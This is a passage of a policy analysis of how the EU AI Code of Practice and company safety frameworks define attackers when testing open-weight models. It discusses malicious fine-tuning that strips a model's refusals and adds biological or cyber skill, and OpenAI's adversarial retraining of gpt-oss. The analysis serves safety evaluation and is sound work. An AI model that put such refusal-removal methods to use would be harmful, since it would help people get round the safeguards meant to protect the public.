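The reporting schedule suits closed models better than open ones. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, and a developer need only submit its report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit a shorter interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the details of elicitation. Officials could therefore learn how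 the developer simulated the attacker three weeks after the weights became public. They could still demand changes to a closed model at that point, but they could not recover copies of an open one, though they could affect the company's next release.

After release, developers must watch for new information, and one suggested method is monitoring software repositories and public forums. If further training materially changes what a model can do, the developer must update its report. Finding a modified version on Hugging Face with new biological capabilities would be a good reason for an update.

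Outsiders see less of a developer's reports than the AI Office does. Developers publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive material. A summary only has to describe results and safeguards at a high level, so a developer could publish one without revealing which attacker it tested against.

### The weight thief has numbers

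The Code is much more specific about people who steal weights. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory must write down which threat actors its security should withstand, including "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company. The wording is close to that of the third of RAND's five attacker tiers.

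The security duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, and the Code gives no figures for any other human attacker. A developer therefore has to plan for attackers who might spend €1 million to steal the weights before an open release, but has no comparable figure for what the same attackers might spend on retraining the model afterwards.

The drafters had reasons to treat thieves and misuse actors differently. Security specialists have long graded intruders, whereas malicious fine-tuning is newer and the skills it requires vary with the type of harm. A fixed figure for a misuse actor could also go out of date as computing gets cheaper. Still, the theft definition shows that a voluntary code can specify a headcount, a period and a budget, and a developer or the AI Office might want to borrow that definition for misuse actors.

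Parts of the definition would transfer easily, because ten people with several months and €1 million makes sense as a description of a group that retrains a model. If each person cost €8,000 a month, four months of work would cost €320,000, leaving €680,000 for computing and data. That remainder is not far from the seven-figure dollar budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss, though theirs was for computing alone.

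The skills in a borrowed definition would have to change to machine-learning engineering and, for biology, laboratory training. Computing power and specialist data would replace the cyberattack infrastructure. The condition about having no access to the company would no longer apply, because everyone has access to the weights.

The definition fits cyberattacks best. Ten professional hackers with their own infrastructure are a plausible end user for a model that finds software flaws, and a tester could measure how much more they achieve with it. A beginner with a laptop and a downloaded model, who has no team or budget, is the worst fit, and a test built around professionals would show little about how much the model helps beginners. The AI Office could reasonably use the form of the definition more than once, with different figures for the modifier and the end user each time, but it shouldn't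 copy the existing figures as if they were final.

### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk, the developer can skip the outside evaluation of that risk. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report for a model that qualifies, but it must still do its own testing.

The reference model can be one that has completed the Code's full process with acceptable risks. It can also be one that was already on the market when the chapter was published, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if nobody has tested it for danger by fine-tuning it.

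This differs from a marginal-risk argument because the reference model has to be safe, not merely available. A developer can't qualify by pointing to a dangerous open-weight model that people can already download. The Code's security rules, however, do take availability into account, and exempt a model that is less capable than some downloadable one.

Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the new model. The developer must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. The two models must have no known differences, for example in design, capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

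The weakness of this comparison for open-weight models is its use of light-weight benchmarks, which are quick tests, often sets of questions that a computer can mark. If both models refuse to answer questions about pathogens, both will score zero, as gpt-oss did on one set of biology questions before OpenAI retrained it. Even without refusals, two models with the same score might respond differently to further training. One might have been trained on far more virology papers, or be large enough to learn more from a small set of specialist examples.

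Developers must run the benchmarks under the same measure as their other evaluations. That measure applies the duty to match misuse actors, so a strict reader could insist on fine-tuning both models before comparing them. But the glossary supports the opposite reading, because in comparisons between models, "model" means a single version. A developer could cite that rule and compare the two released versions with their refusals in place.

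The other two conditions should catch the plainest abuses. A developer could hardly use a closed model as the reference for an open one, because publishing the weights creates a new scenario in which outsiders retrain them. It also couldn't ignore having filtered dangerous data out of the old model's training but not the new one's. But the third condition covers only known differences, and a difference that appears only after fine-tuning stays unknown until someone fine-tunes the models. The route can therefore miss this kind of risk when both models have open weights. Running the same modest fine-tuning attack on both would address this with little effort, and the duty to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in these comparisons gives the AI Office a reason to request it.

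### Who signed

The Code binds only its signatories. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had already announced that it would not sign when the first signatures came in, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list also lacks Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are among the most widely used.

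The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that companies that don't sign the Code must show compliance with the AI Act by other means. They would argue about Article 55 directly and have not committed to match "misuse actors", so the Code's most useful sentence on attackers doesn't bind several of the developers for whom it matters most.

On December 1, 2026, Amazon, a signatory, released Ergo, which it calls a frontier open-weights model (Amazon, 2026). If Ergo counts as a model with systemic risk, Amazon must give the AI Office a Model Report on it, and its testing before release had to match the relevant misuse actors. On capability alone, Ergo's status is debatable. Amazon reports that Ergo scores 74.2 percent on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, slightly ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at 71.2 percent. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Ergo scores 21.3 percent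 and GPT-6 Astra scores 67.9 percent. Ergo could still fall under the Act's presumption because of the amount of computing used to train it.

In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and urged the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks specific to the most capable models. They worried that hundreds of models would soon cross the computing threshold. Their concern about paperwork is fair, but a narrower scope could exempt many open-weight models from these duties, and the Code would then not require their developers to match any attacker in their tests.

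### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models for its own evaluations, fine developers and require them to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that the Office can order a developer to take a model off the market.

Access to the model may be the most useful of these powers. The AI Office could fine-tune an open-weight model itself, without anyone's permission, and compare the result with the developer's. It needs its power to demand documents to get what it can't download: the scenarios, the training data for the simulated attack, and the developer's reasons for stopping where it did.

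The AI Office began using that power quickly. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might be the people most likely to report that a company deliberately chose a weak attacker.

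The AI Office has limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, while the Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If only 5 to 15 companies fall under the systemic-risk duties, a staff of 36 would provide two to seven people per company. That is enough to read every scenario and question the choice of attacker, but probably not enough to repeat a large fine-tuning attack for each release.

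Officials could avoid some of this work by explaining what they expect. The drafters asked the AI Office to supplement the Code with continuing guidance, and the signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, meant to keep their application of the Code consistent. Either would be a suitable way to agree on who counts as a relevant misuse actor for an open release. Developers can also consult unofficial examples. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, is a sample policy for a hypothetical developer that draws mainly on the Code, though following it would not protect a company from a regulator who disagreed.

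## Novices, experts and determined actors in company frameworks

The Code lets each signatory decide which misuse actors are relevant, and California's law mainly requires developers to disclose their approach. Companies therefore make much of this choice in their own frontier safety frameworks, which describe attackers in two main places. A capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or blocks a release, often specifies the end user whom the model would help to build a weapon or break into a network. A passage on elicitation explains how hard the company will try to bring out what the model can do, and implies someone who modifies the model, often without mentioning them.

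Readers can badly misjudge a framework if they infer how a company tests its model from the kind of attacker it worries about. A company that worries about novices may still have its best engineers retrain the model before testing it, and one that worries about experts may test the model without modifying its weights.

### The end user in the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it gives "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model can reach the upper threshold, Critical, by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, keeps the same novice and expert actors. For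 cyberattacks, it adds "small organizations" as the actors who benefit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) differ in how they distinguish novices, experts and determined actors. The table compares them with four older policies, as quoted by Zhang.

| Developer and date | End user for chemical and biological weapons | End user for cyberattacks |
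|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | A novice with a basic relevant technical background (known threats); an expert (new threats) | "Small organizations", in the 2026 document only |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree (known weapons); a "well-resourced team" (new weapons) | No separate cyber threshold |
| Google, April 2026 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | None named |
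| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors; a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors; a group with extensive resources | None named |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | A medium-skilled actor, for example with a science education; an expert with a doctorate-level education | Actors from "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "A non-subject matter expert" | A moderately skilled actor, for example with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations |
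| G42, February 2025 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | None named, apart from a "determined actor" |
| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | An expert; a talented undergraduate-level computer scientist with three months and $1 million of computing |

Company frameworks classify the same person differently. A recent biology graduate is a novice under OpenAI's definition, has a basic technical background under Anthropic's, and is probably medium-skilled under Microsoft's. G42's beginner knows less than a person in any of these categories. Two companies could therefore both report that their model gives novices little help after testing it on quite different people. OpenAI's "novice" is the most likely to mislead a lay reader, because the definition excludes most of the public.

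Google grades attackers by resources instead of skill. An unemployed virologist would want very different help from a model than a wealthy amateur would. Meta grades its weakest group by skill alone, the next by skill and resources, and the strongest by resources alone.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives the fullest description of the attacker, specifying an education level, a time period and a budget. Few undergraduates have $1 million to spend on computing, but a criminal group could easily hire such a student. The quoted wording also doesn't specify how the money would be used. The student could retrain the model or run the original thousands of times, and a tester would have to simulate these differently.

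Several of the cyber thresholds don't specify an attacker. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes what the model can do to "reasonably hardened targets", and its Critical level describes a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. This is partly reasonable, because the user's skill matters much less when the model does the hacking itself than it does in laboratory work. But the attacker still has to pay for computing and decide how many attempts the model gets, and the thresholds don't set a budget or a number of attempts.

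### What the end user has without the model

Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's framework covers a catastrophic outcome only if nobody can cause it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The previous version, Meta (2025), did not include that last condition.

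These baselines leave out existing open-weight models, so a novice who could get the same help from last year's models still counts as having gained from the new one. This keeps a company from declaring each release harmless because the previous one was nearly as dangerous, and it means the thresholds measure something broader than marginal risk.

Marginal risk can also affect what companies do about a dangerous model. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, but it must first assess that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google can consider what other public models offer when it judges the remaining risk. A company that publishes weights could make either argument without changing its description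 of the novice.

### Zhang's survey of twelve developers

Zhang reviewed twelve developers' frameworks as they stood on April 21, 2026, and extracted each description of an attacker related to weapons or cyberattacks. He found none in either area for Cohere, NAVER or Nvidia. Anthropic and xAI had none for cyberattacks. Some of the others used labels such as "low-skilled" without explaining them.

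Zhang asks what makes someone an expert and what separates medium skill from low. Several of these companies also promise realistic testing, and he argues that nobody can check such a promise until the company specifies which attacker the test should imitate. He is right, and a closer reading of the documents strengthens his case.

The quotations from Google, Meta and OpenAI largely match their frameworks, but the survey puts attackers with different roles in the same column. For Google, it lists "well-resourced state actors" under cyberattacks, but Google's framework uses the phrase in a passage on how well to guard the weights, where it describes who might steal them. Anthropic's phrase "strongest and most plausible threat actors" also comes from a discussion of security against theft. Zhang takes "terrorists" and "professional hackers" from page 16 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where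 an appendix on safeguards begins.

One of Meta's entries describes how hard the model's task is, not an attacker. It refers to software flaws that teams of human experts would need at least a month to find. Zhang also says that Meta considers an attacker's costs and access to laboratories, but Meta writes only that it "may" do so.

Apart from thieves and actors mentioned only as measures of difficulty, the Google and Meta frameworks describe no end user who would carry out cyberattacks. A tester looking for an attacker to simulate would therefore find less in these frameworks than the survey suggests.

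### How much money "well-resourced" means

Anthropic has revised its policy since the survey. Version 3.1, in force in April and quoted by Zhang, describes the attackers for new chemical and biological weapons as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.4, in force since July 8, describes a "well-resourced team" instead. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes.

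Other things being equal, the change to a stronger attacker makes the framework stricter for developers. A team with more of its own money and talent needs less help from the model, so a model reaches the threshold sooner.

Anthropic also specifies that the team could not complete the weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The threshold is whether the model can take that specialist's place. This is a better specification than "expert" because a tester knows what to give the simulated team and what to withhold. However, the budget is vague, since "millions" could mean two million or ninety million, and there is no deadline.

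Elsewhere, "well-resourced" has no figure attached. Meta refers to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" without defining it. Google uses "well-resourced" for states in one passage and for outsiders without state backing in another. What counts as well-resourced also depends on the kind of actor. In another example from Zhang's paper, Anthropic could not rule out in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme may well have more money than a well-resourced criminal gang.

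Budgets also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's budget of millions of dollars would pay for an entire weapons programme, including staff and laboratory work, while the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for its gpt-oss test was for computing alone. Two companies could therefore both assume a million-dollar attacker but expect very different amounts of retraining.

### The modifier in the elicitation clause

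The elicitation clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions open weights directly. Tests should approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", and OpenAI adjusts them to the access attackers will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". For both open and closed models, testers also use the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks). They test a version that almost never refuses.

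Since that version already no longer refuses requests, the extra fine-tuning for open weights would add little unless it also taught the model more about the dangerous field. On this reading, the clause covers both aims of malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI pursued both with gpt-oss. But the clause doesn't specify how much training to do. The "high end" could mean the best-equipped tenth of likely attackers or the single strongest one, and OpenAI itself forecasts what to expect.

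The clause is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's thresholds. It concerns what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract, and for the High threshold in biology that adversary is a novice. Someone with only a basic technical background is unlikely to retrain a large model well. The two passages are consistent only if someone more skilled retrains the model for the novice, which the clause does not mention.

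OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. The section on accepting risk repeats that one round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but omits the example about fine-tuning in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The commitment remains, because OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

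Microsoft instead writes, in the sentence Zhang quotes, that the resources a tester puts into elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors". Microsoft doesn't mention fine-tuning or open release in that sentence, but the wording could cover both indirectly, because an attacker with the weights can spend money on retraining that a customer of a closed model might have to spend on prompting.

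Extrapolation is practical because the company doesn't have to match a rich attacker's spending. Suppose testers retrain a model for $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and its score rises by five points with each tenfold increase. They could then project another five points for $1 million. The projection would fail if the larger budget paid for a different method or for data that the testers never had. The need to extrapolate depends on the actor. Microsoft's cyber thresholds range from low-skilled people to well-resourced experts, and testers may already have spent more than a low-skilled attacker could.

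Google aims to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", taking into account the systems people are likely to build with the model. (Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it answers.) Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but Google doesn't mention it in this passage or set a separate standard there for open release. In a note on AI research capabilities, Google acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, so it concludes that evaluations should be conservative.

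Google's rules on accepting risk treat open release as an exception to weight security. Google can accept a lower level of security for a dangerous model if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It must still find that its deployment safeguards have reduced the remaining risk from misuse to an acceptable level, which will be hard to show if anyone can remove those safeguards. The exception doesn't specify an attacker, so Google has to take its assumptions about the attacker from elsewhere.

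Anthropic does not commit to particular evaluations in advance, and reports its evidence in periodic Risk Reports. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that all developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous by using their products or stealing their weights. The recommendation understandably omits people who freely download the weights, since Anthropic's own models are closed, but an open-weight developer would have to rewrite it before applying it.

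Meta's best-known description of the attacker is "competent, incentivized adversaries". Zhang cites it among the companies' hopes for realistic evaluation, but Meta's framework uses it more narrowly, for testing whether safeguards hold. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who reach it through a programming interface and use jailbreaks or other advanced prompting. For open weights, or a closed model with a fine-tuning service, it "would additionally consider" attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training, so open release makes the standard tougher. The framework doesn't specify how competent these attackers are or what they can spend.

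### "Even a determined actor"

The phrase "even a determined actor" comes from the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Zhang quotes only those four words and lists them under both weapons and cyberattacks, so it is somewhat unclear what G42 expects the actor to be unable to do.

The evidence favours reading G42's "determined actor" as a standard for safeguards. Zhang finds the biology beginner on page 5 of the document and a list of techniques, including prompt engineering and fine-tuning, on pages 4 and 5, but the determined actor does not appear until page 8. The word "even" also supports this reading, because a safeguard is reassuring if even a determined attacker fails to get past it, whereas a capability threshold is alarming if even a beginner could succeed with the model's help. The list of techniques, including fine-tuning, is a better guide to how G42 tests for capability.

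"Determined" describes an attacker's motivation but doesn't specify their skill or budget. A teenager with an old laptop can be as determined as an intelligence service. The word does exclude someone who gives up after the first refusal, so a tester should at least allow for repeated attempts and some patience.

For open weights, the phrase "determined actors" could therefore set a standard that is almost trivial or impossible to meet. If determined actors only type prompts, a model with good refusal training might pass, but the result would reveal little about what happens after release. If they also fine-tune the model, then according to Casper and colleagues, no refusal training would be enough to pass. Meta's term "incentivized" has the same weakness, though Meta does at least list what its adversaries can do to the model.

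### Meta's framework in detail

Meta has released both open and closed models, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that the standards in its framework apply to frontier models however the company deploys them. The framework is therefore a good case for examining whether a developer can specify different attackers for open and closed releases.

Meta's 2026 framework is stricter than the 2025 version in some ways and more permissive in others. Under the 2025 version, Meta would stop developing a model at the critical level if it could not reduce the risk, and would not release a model at the high level until it had done so. The 2026 version changed the headings for these levels from "Stop development" and "Do not release" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

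The main test for reaching the two levels has become easier to meet. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that it was the essential controlling factor. Now it only has to "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. Strong attackers therefore matter more in the assessment, because a skilled group that could manage without the model might still find it a material help.

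The chemical and biological scenarios pair three kinds of actor with three kinds of weapon. Small cells with low or moderate skill get help with known weapons of medium impact. A well-resourced, high-skilled group produces a known high-impact agent or upgrades a weaker one to the same level of impact. A group with extensive resources speeds up work on an agent with new capabilities. The framework does not define the skill levels or give any scenario a budget or deadline.

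Meta lists examples of the capabilities a model would need for each scenario. For the small cells, these include doctorate-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and the ability to summarise technical material for non-experts. A reader can infer that the attackers lack these abilities, but a moderately skilled actor could still be a laboratory technician or a chemistry teacher, who would need very different amounts of practical help.

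### Elicitation that depends on the release

Meta evaluates a model planned for closed release with the tools and supporting software suited to that release. If it is considering publishing the weights, it "will engage in domain-specific capability training" to try to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities. Separately, it may fine-tune a version that doesn't refuse. The domain training is a firmer commitment than OpenAI's bracketed example, and it clearly covers added capability as well as lost refusals.

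The trigger is also sensible. The harder test applies as soon as Meta is considering an open release, so the company can't delay it by leaving its plans vague.

Meta's framework doesn't specify how much training this involves or what data it uses. An upper limit suggests the strongest attacker possible, whereas Meta's safeguards need only withstand attacks that are "realistic given the deployment strategy and threat scenario". Meta does have a stopping rule for tests in which the model works as an agent. It gives the model a generous amount of text to work with, up to the most the model can handle at once or until its performance levels off. Meta could use a similar rule for training and continue until the score stopped rising. It would then not have to guess the attacker's budget, but the training would be expensive, and better data might raise the score again.

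Meta is most exact about cyberattacks, for which it specifies the number of attempts. Testers start with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta concludes that it poses no more than moderate risk. If it solves 75 percent or more in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk until testers have run more realistic trials. For open-weight releases, testers also measure performance after fine-tuning, but the example in the framework uses ten tries for every kind of release.

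Ten tries may be a reasonable limit for an attacker who pays for each attempt and risks losing the account, but someone running a downloaded model can make many more. Suppose a model solves each simple challenge on 12 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. It would solve about 72 percent of the challenges in ten tries, which is below Meta's threshold, and about 92 percent in 20. Extra attempts help less against a real network, where a failed intrusion may alert the defenders, but they have little downside when the attacker is searching a private copy of a program for flaws.

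### Small modifications and later release

Meta's framework presumes that "non-material" modifications, such as minor fine-tuning or connecting the model to new tools, leave a model's risk level unchanged even if they increase its capabilities in a dangerous field. The modified model remains subject to at least equivalent safeguards, and Meta does not have to write a new report unless the change meets a listed condition, such as a substantial increase in computing or the crossing of a risk threshold. OpenAI has a comparable rule for models it fine-tunes or compresses from one that did not reach its High threshold.

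The presumption is reasonable for a company's own updates, since a full biological evaluation after every minor change, such as an improvement to the model's French, would be excessive. But it would be a mistake to apply it to changes made by outsiders. Capability training is meant to test whether a small amount of fine-tuning can push an open model over a threshold. Meta also can't hold outsiders to "equivalent" safeguards once they have downloaded the weights.

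The framework does not define "material." One condition that triggers a new report after a change is that the model has crossed a risk threshold, but Meta may not know whether it has until it runs the tests. This poses little difficulty for a model that started well below the threshold, but one that started just below it should probably not get the benefit of the presumption.

Meta might also release a model as a closed product and publish the weights later. It promises to update its report promptly if a change, such as a move from closed to open release, materially alters the earlier assessment. OpenAI goes a little further and lists releasing weights among the changes that can bring a model back under its framework for testing. Neither company could rely on its original results, because the first tests of a closed product might not have included an attacker who retrains the model.

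The promise concerns the report, and "promptly" does not necessarily mean before the release. Meta's commitment to capability training resolves most of this problem, since it applies while Meta is still deciding whether to release the model. Under a cautious reading of both commitments, Meta would retrain and test the model first, then publish the weights and the new report on the same day. The framework would be clearer if it required that order.

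### What happens above the threshold

The attacker Meta assumes in its capability tests matters more for open models because Meta's usual safeguards stop being effective once the weights are released. If a model reaches the high risk level for chemical or biological weapons, Meta will not deploy it externally without strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. One illustrative requirement uses BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent under a typical set of attacks.

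An open-weight model would probably fail the second part if the attacks included retraining, since the stripped models Tech Against Terrorism tested rarely refused anything. Meta doesn't say whether the typical set includes retraining, but its description of adversaries for open releases suggests it should.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar problem. It describes three protections against malicious users: refusals that withstand attack, monitoring, and limiting access to people the company trusts. None is dependable once the weights are public, so a high rating should nearly rule out an open release for both companies. That rating depends on how the company simulated an attacker modifying the model, and neither framework sets a minimum budget for the simulation.

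### Chinese developers of open-weight models

Zhang's survey and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover the same twelve developers, none of which is Chinese. Both omit DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax.

Zhang writes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have "largely not participated in public threat actor disclosure". He adds that the companies most exposed to misuse after release therefore have the least developed public language for describing attackers. A company can run serious tests without publishing a framework, and may describe some of them in a technical report, so neither survey is evidence that these developers do no testing.

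A developer's tests are harder to judge when it has not published a framework, because outsiders have no written commitment to compare them with. Meta promised in its framework to do capability training before an open release, so outsiders could cite that promise if Meta left the training out.

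## "Determined attackers": the gpt-oss test and later open releases

OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, about four months after committing in its Preparedness Framework to run fine-tuning tests on open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues published their account of those tests the same day.

The OpenAI researchers who tested gpt-oss were worried about "determined attackers", a phrase that, like G42's "determined actor", describes only motivation. To run an experiment, they had to decide what the attacker knew and what resources the attacker had.

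### The adversary OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary with machine-learning expertise, a seven-figure computing budget, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and the ability to collect training data from a dangerous field. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do substantial further training on the finished model.

This description is more exact than most published descriptions of an attacker, but it leaves a lot open. Seven figures could mean $1 million or nearly $10 million. The description includes no headcount or deadline, and it doesn't specify whether the adversary is a biologist. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the document describing the model's abilities and risks, is vaguer. It gives the adversary "a large budget of compute" without a figure and leaves out the upper limit on what the adversary could build, so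 someone who read only the card couldn't tell whether OpenAI had a start-up or a state in mind.

The Preparedness Framework supplied some of the assumptions, namely the novice end user in biology and the aim of matching the high end of what attackers were likely to achieve. The researchers chose the budget, the upper limit, the training method and the data. They also gave more weight to marginal risk than OpenAI had in earlier releases. They did not fine-tune for the third danger the framework tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because they thought a little extra training was unlikely to add much there.

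The framework's thresholds for cyberattacks didn't specify an end user. The researchers assumed a professional hacker because they expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations. For biology, the same test of gpt-oss assumes a beginner.

The simulated attacker had better tools than the one the paper describes. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal techniques and the training system behind its reasoning models, neither of which a criminal group with a few million dollars could have bought. That fits their stated aim of estimating what "the most sophisticated actors" could do, although they also call the adversary "realistic".

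It is harder to tell whether OpenAI spent close to the seven-figure budget it assumes the attacker has. OpenAI doesn't report what the test's training runs cost, and its model card leaves cost estimates for later work, so nobody outside the company can check.

### The biology results

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it on biological material and on searching the web, which had helped earlier OpenAI models with biology questions. The table gives the main results for biology and cyberattacks. Most of the expert scores come from biologists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory work.

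| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the first, above the second | One point above |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
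| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None measured | No comparison | Three points below |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | None measured | No comparison | Both 0% |

The argument relies largely on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its High threshold, so a retrained gpt-oss that falls short of o3 should be below the threshold too. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

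The margin in biology was narrower than it appears in the table. METR (2025), which reviewed the experiment, describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI reports that SecureBio still rated the retrained model below o3 in reliability and depth after a wider assessment that included manual probing.

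The one-point lead over o3 means very little. The paper's figures come from a near-final version of gpt-oss. The model card covers the released version, and there o3 leads on that test as well.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. The released gpt-oss could already browse, and removing refusals is cheap. If they are right, an attacker with a budget far below seven figures might have achieved most of the same gains.

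Before release, OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, the researchers removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without the halving. The two models then did about equally well on biology, which may mean that an attacker would gain little by restoring the missing data. But the researchers did not try restoring it, and they list adding back the filtered documents among the ways an attacker might beat their result.

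### The comparison with other open models

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, the leading open-weight models of mid-2025. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on hands-on knowledge, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA, and was within the margin of error of all three on the long-form questions. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other models both before and after retraining.

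The comparison was uneven because the researchers did not retrain the other models or give them the same tools. They point out that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. This bias is cautious because it works against the company's argument that its release adds little risk. In a fairer comparison, which used the released gpt-oss without browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

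That conclusion depended partly on timing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and SecureBio's assessment had used only the DeepSeek model. If OpenAI had finished before those two releases, gpt-oss would have appeared to add more risk, even with the same weights and attacker.

### The cyber results

Wallace and colleagues trained the cyber version of gpt-oss on 264 competition-style hacking challenges, with access to a command line and a web browser. It improved slightly on a separate set of professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. They also tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

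The simulated networks were harder because the model had to work through several steps of an intrusion. No model, including o3, completed any of the five unaided. The two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that the models scored zero "unless they were given hints", while OpenAI writes in the card that no model succeeded even with hints.

This difference matters because the researchers had in mind an advanced hacker, who would plan the operation and give the model the tedious parts. Of the tests in the experiment, one with hints comes closest to that arrangement. The unaided score measures how well the model carries out an attack on its own, which is different from how much it helps a professional.

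The written description of the attacker also leaves out the number of attempts. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching open-source code for flaws, but that it would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The estimate is rough because they extrapolated it from a simple formula fitted to a few points.

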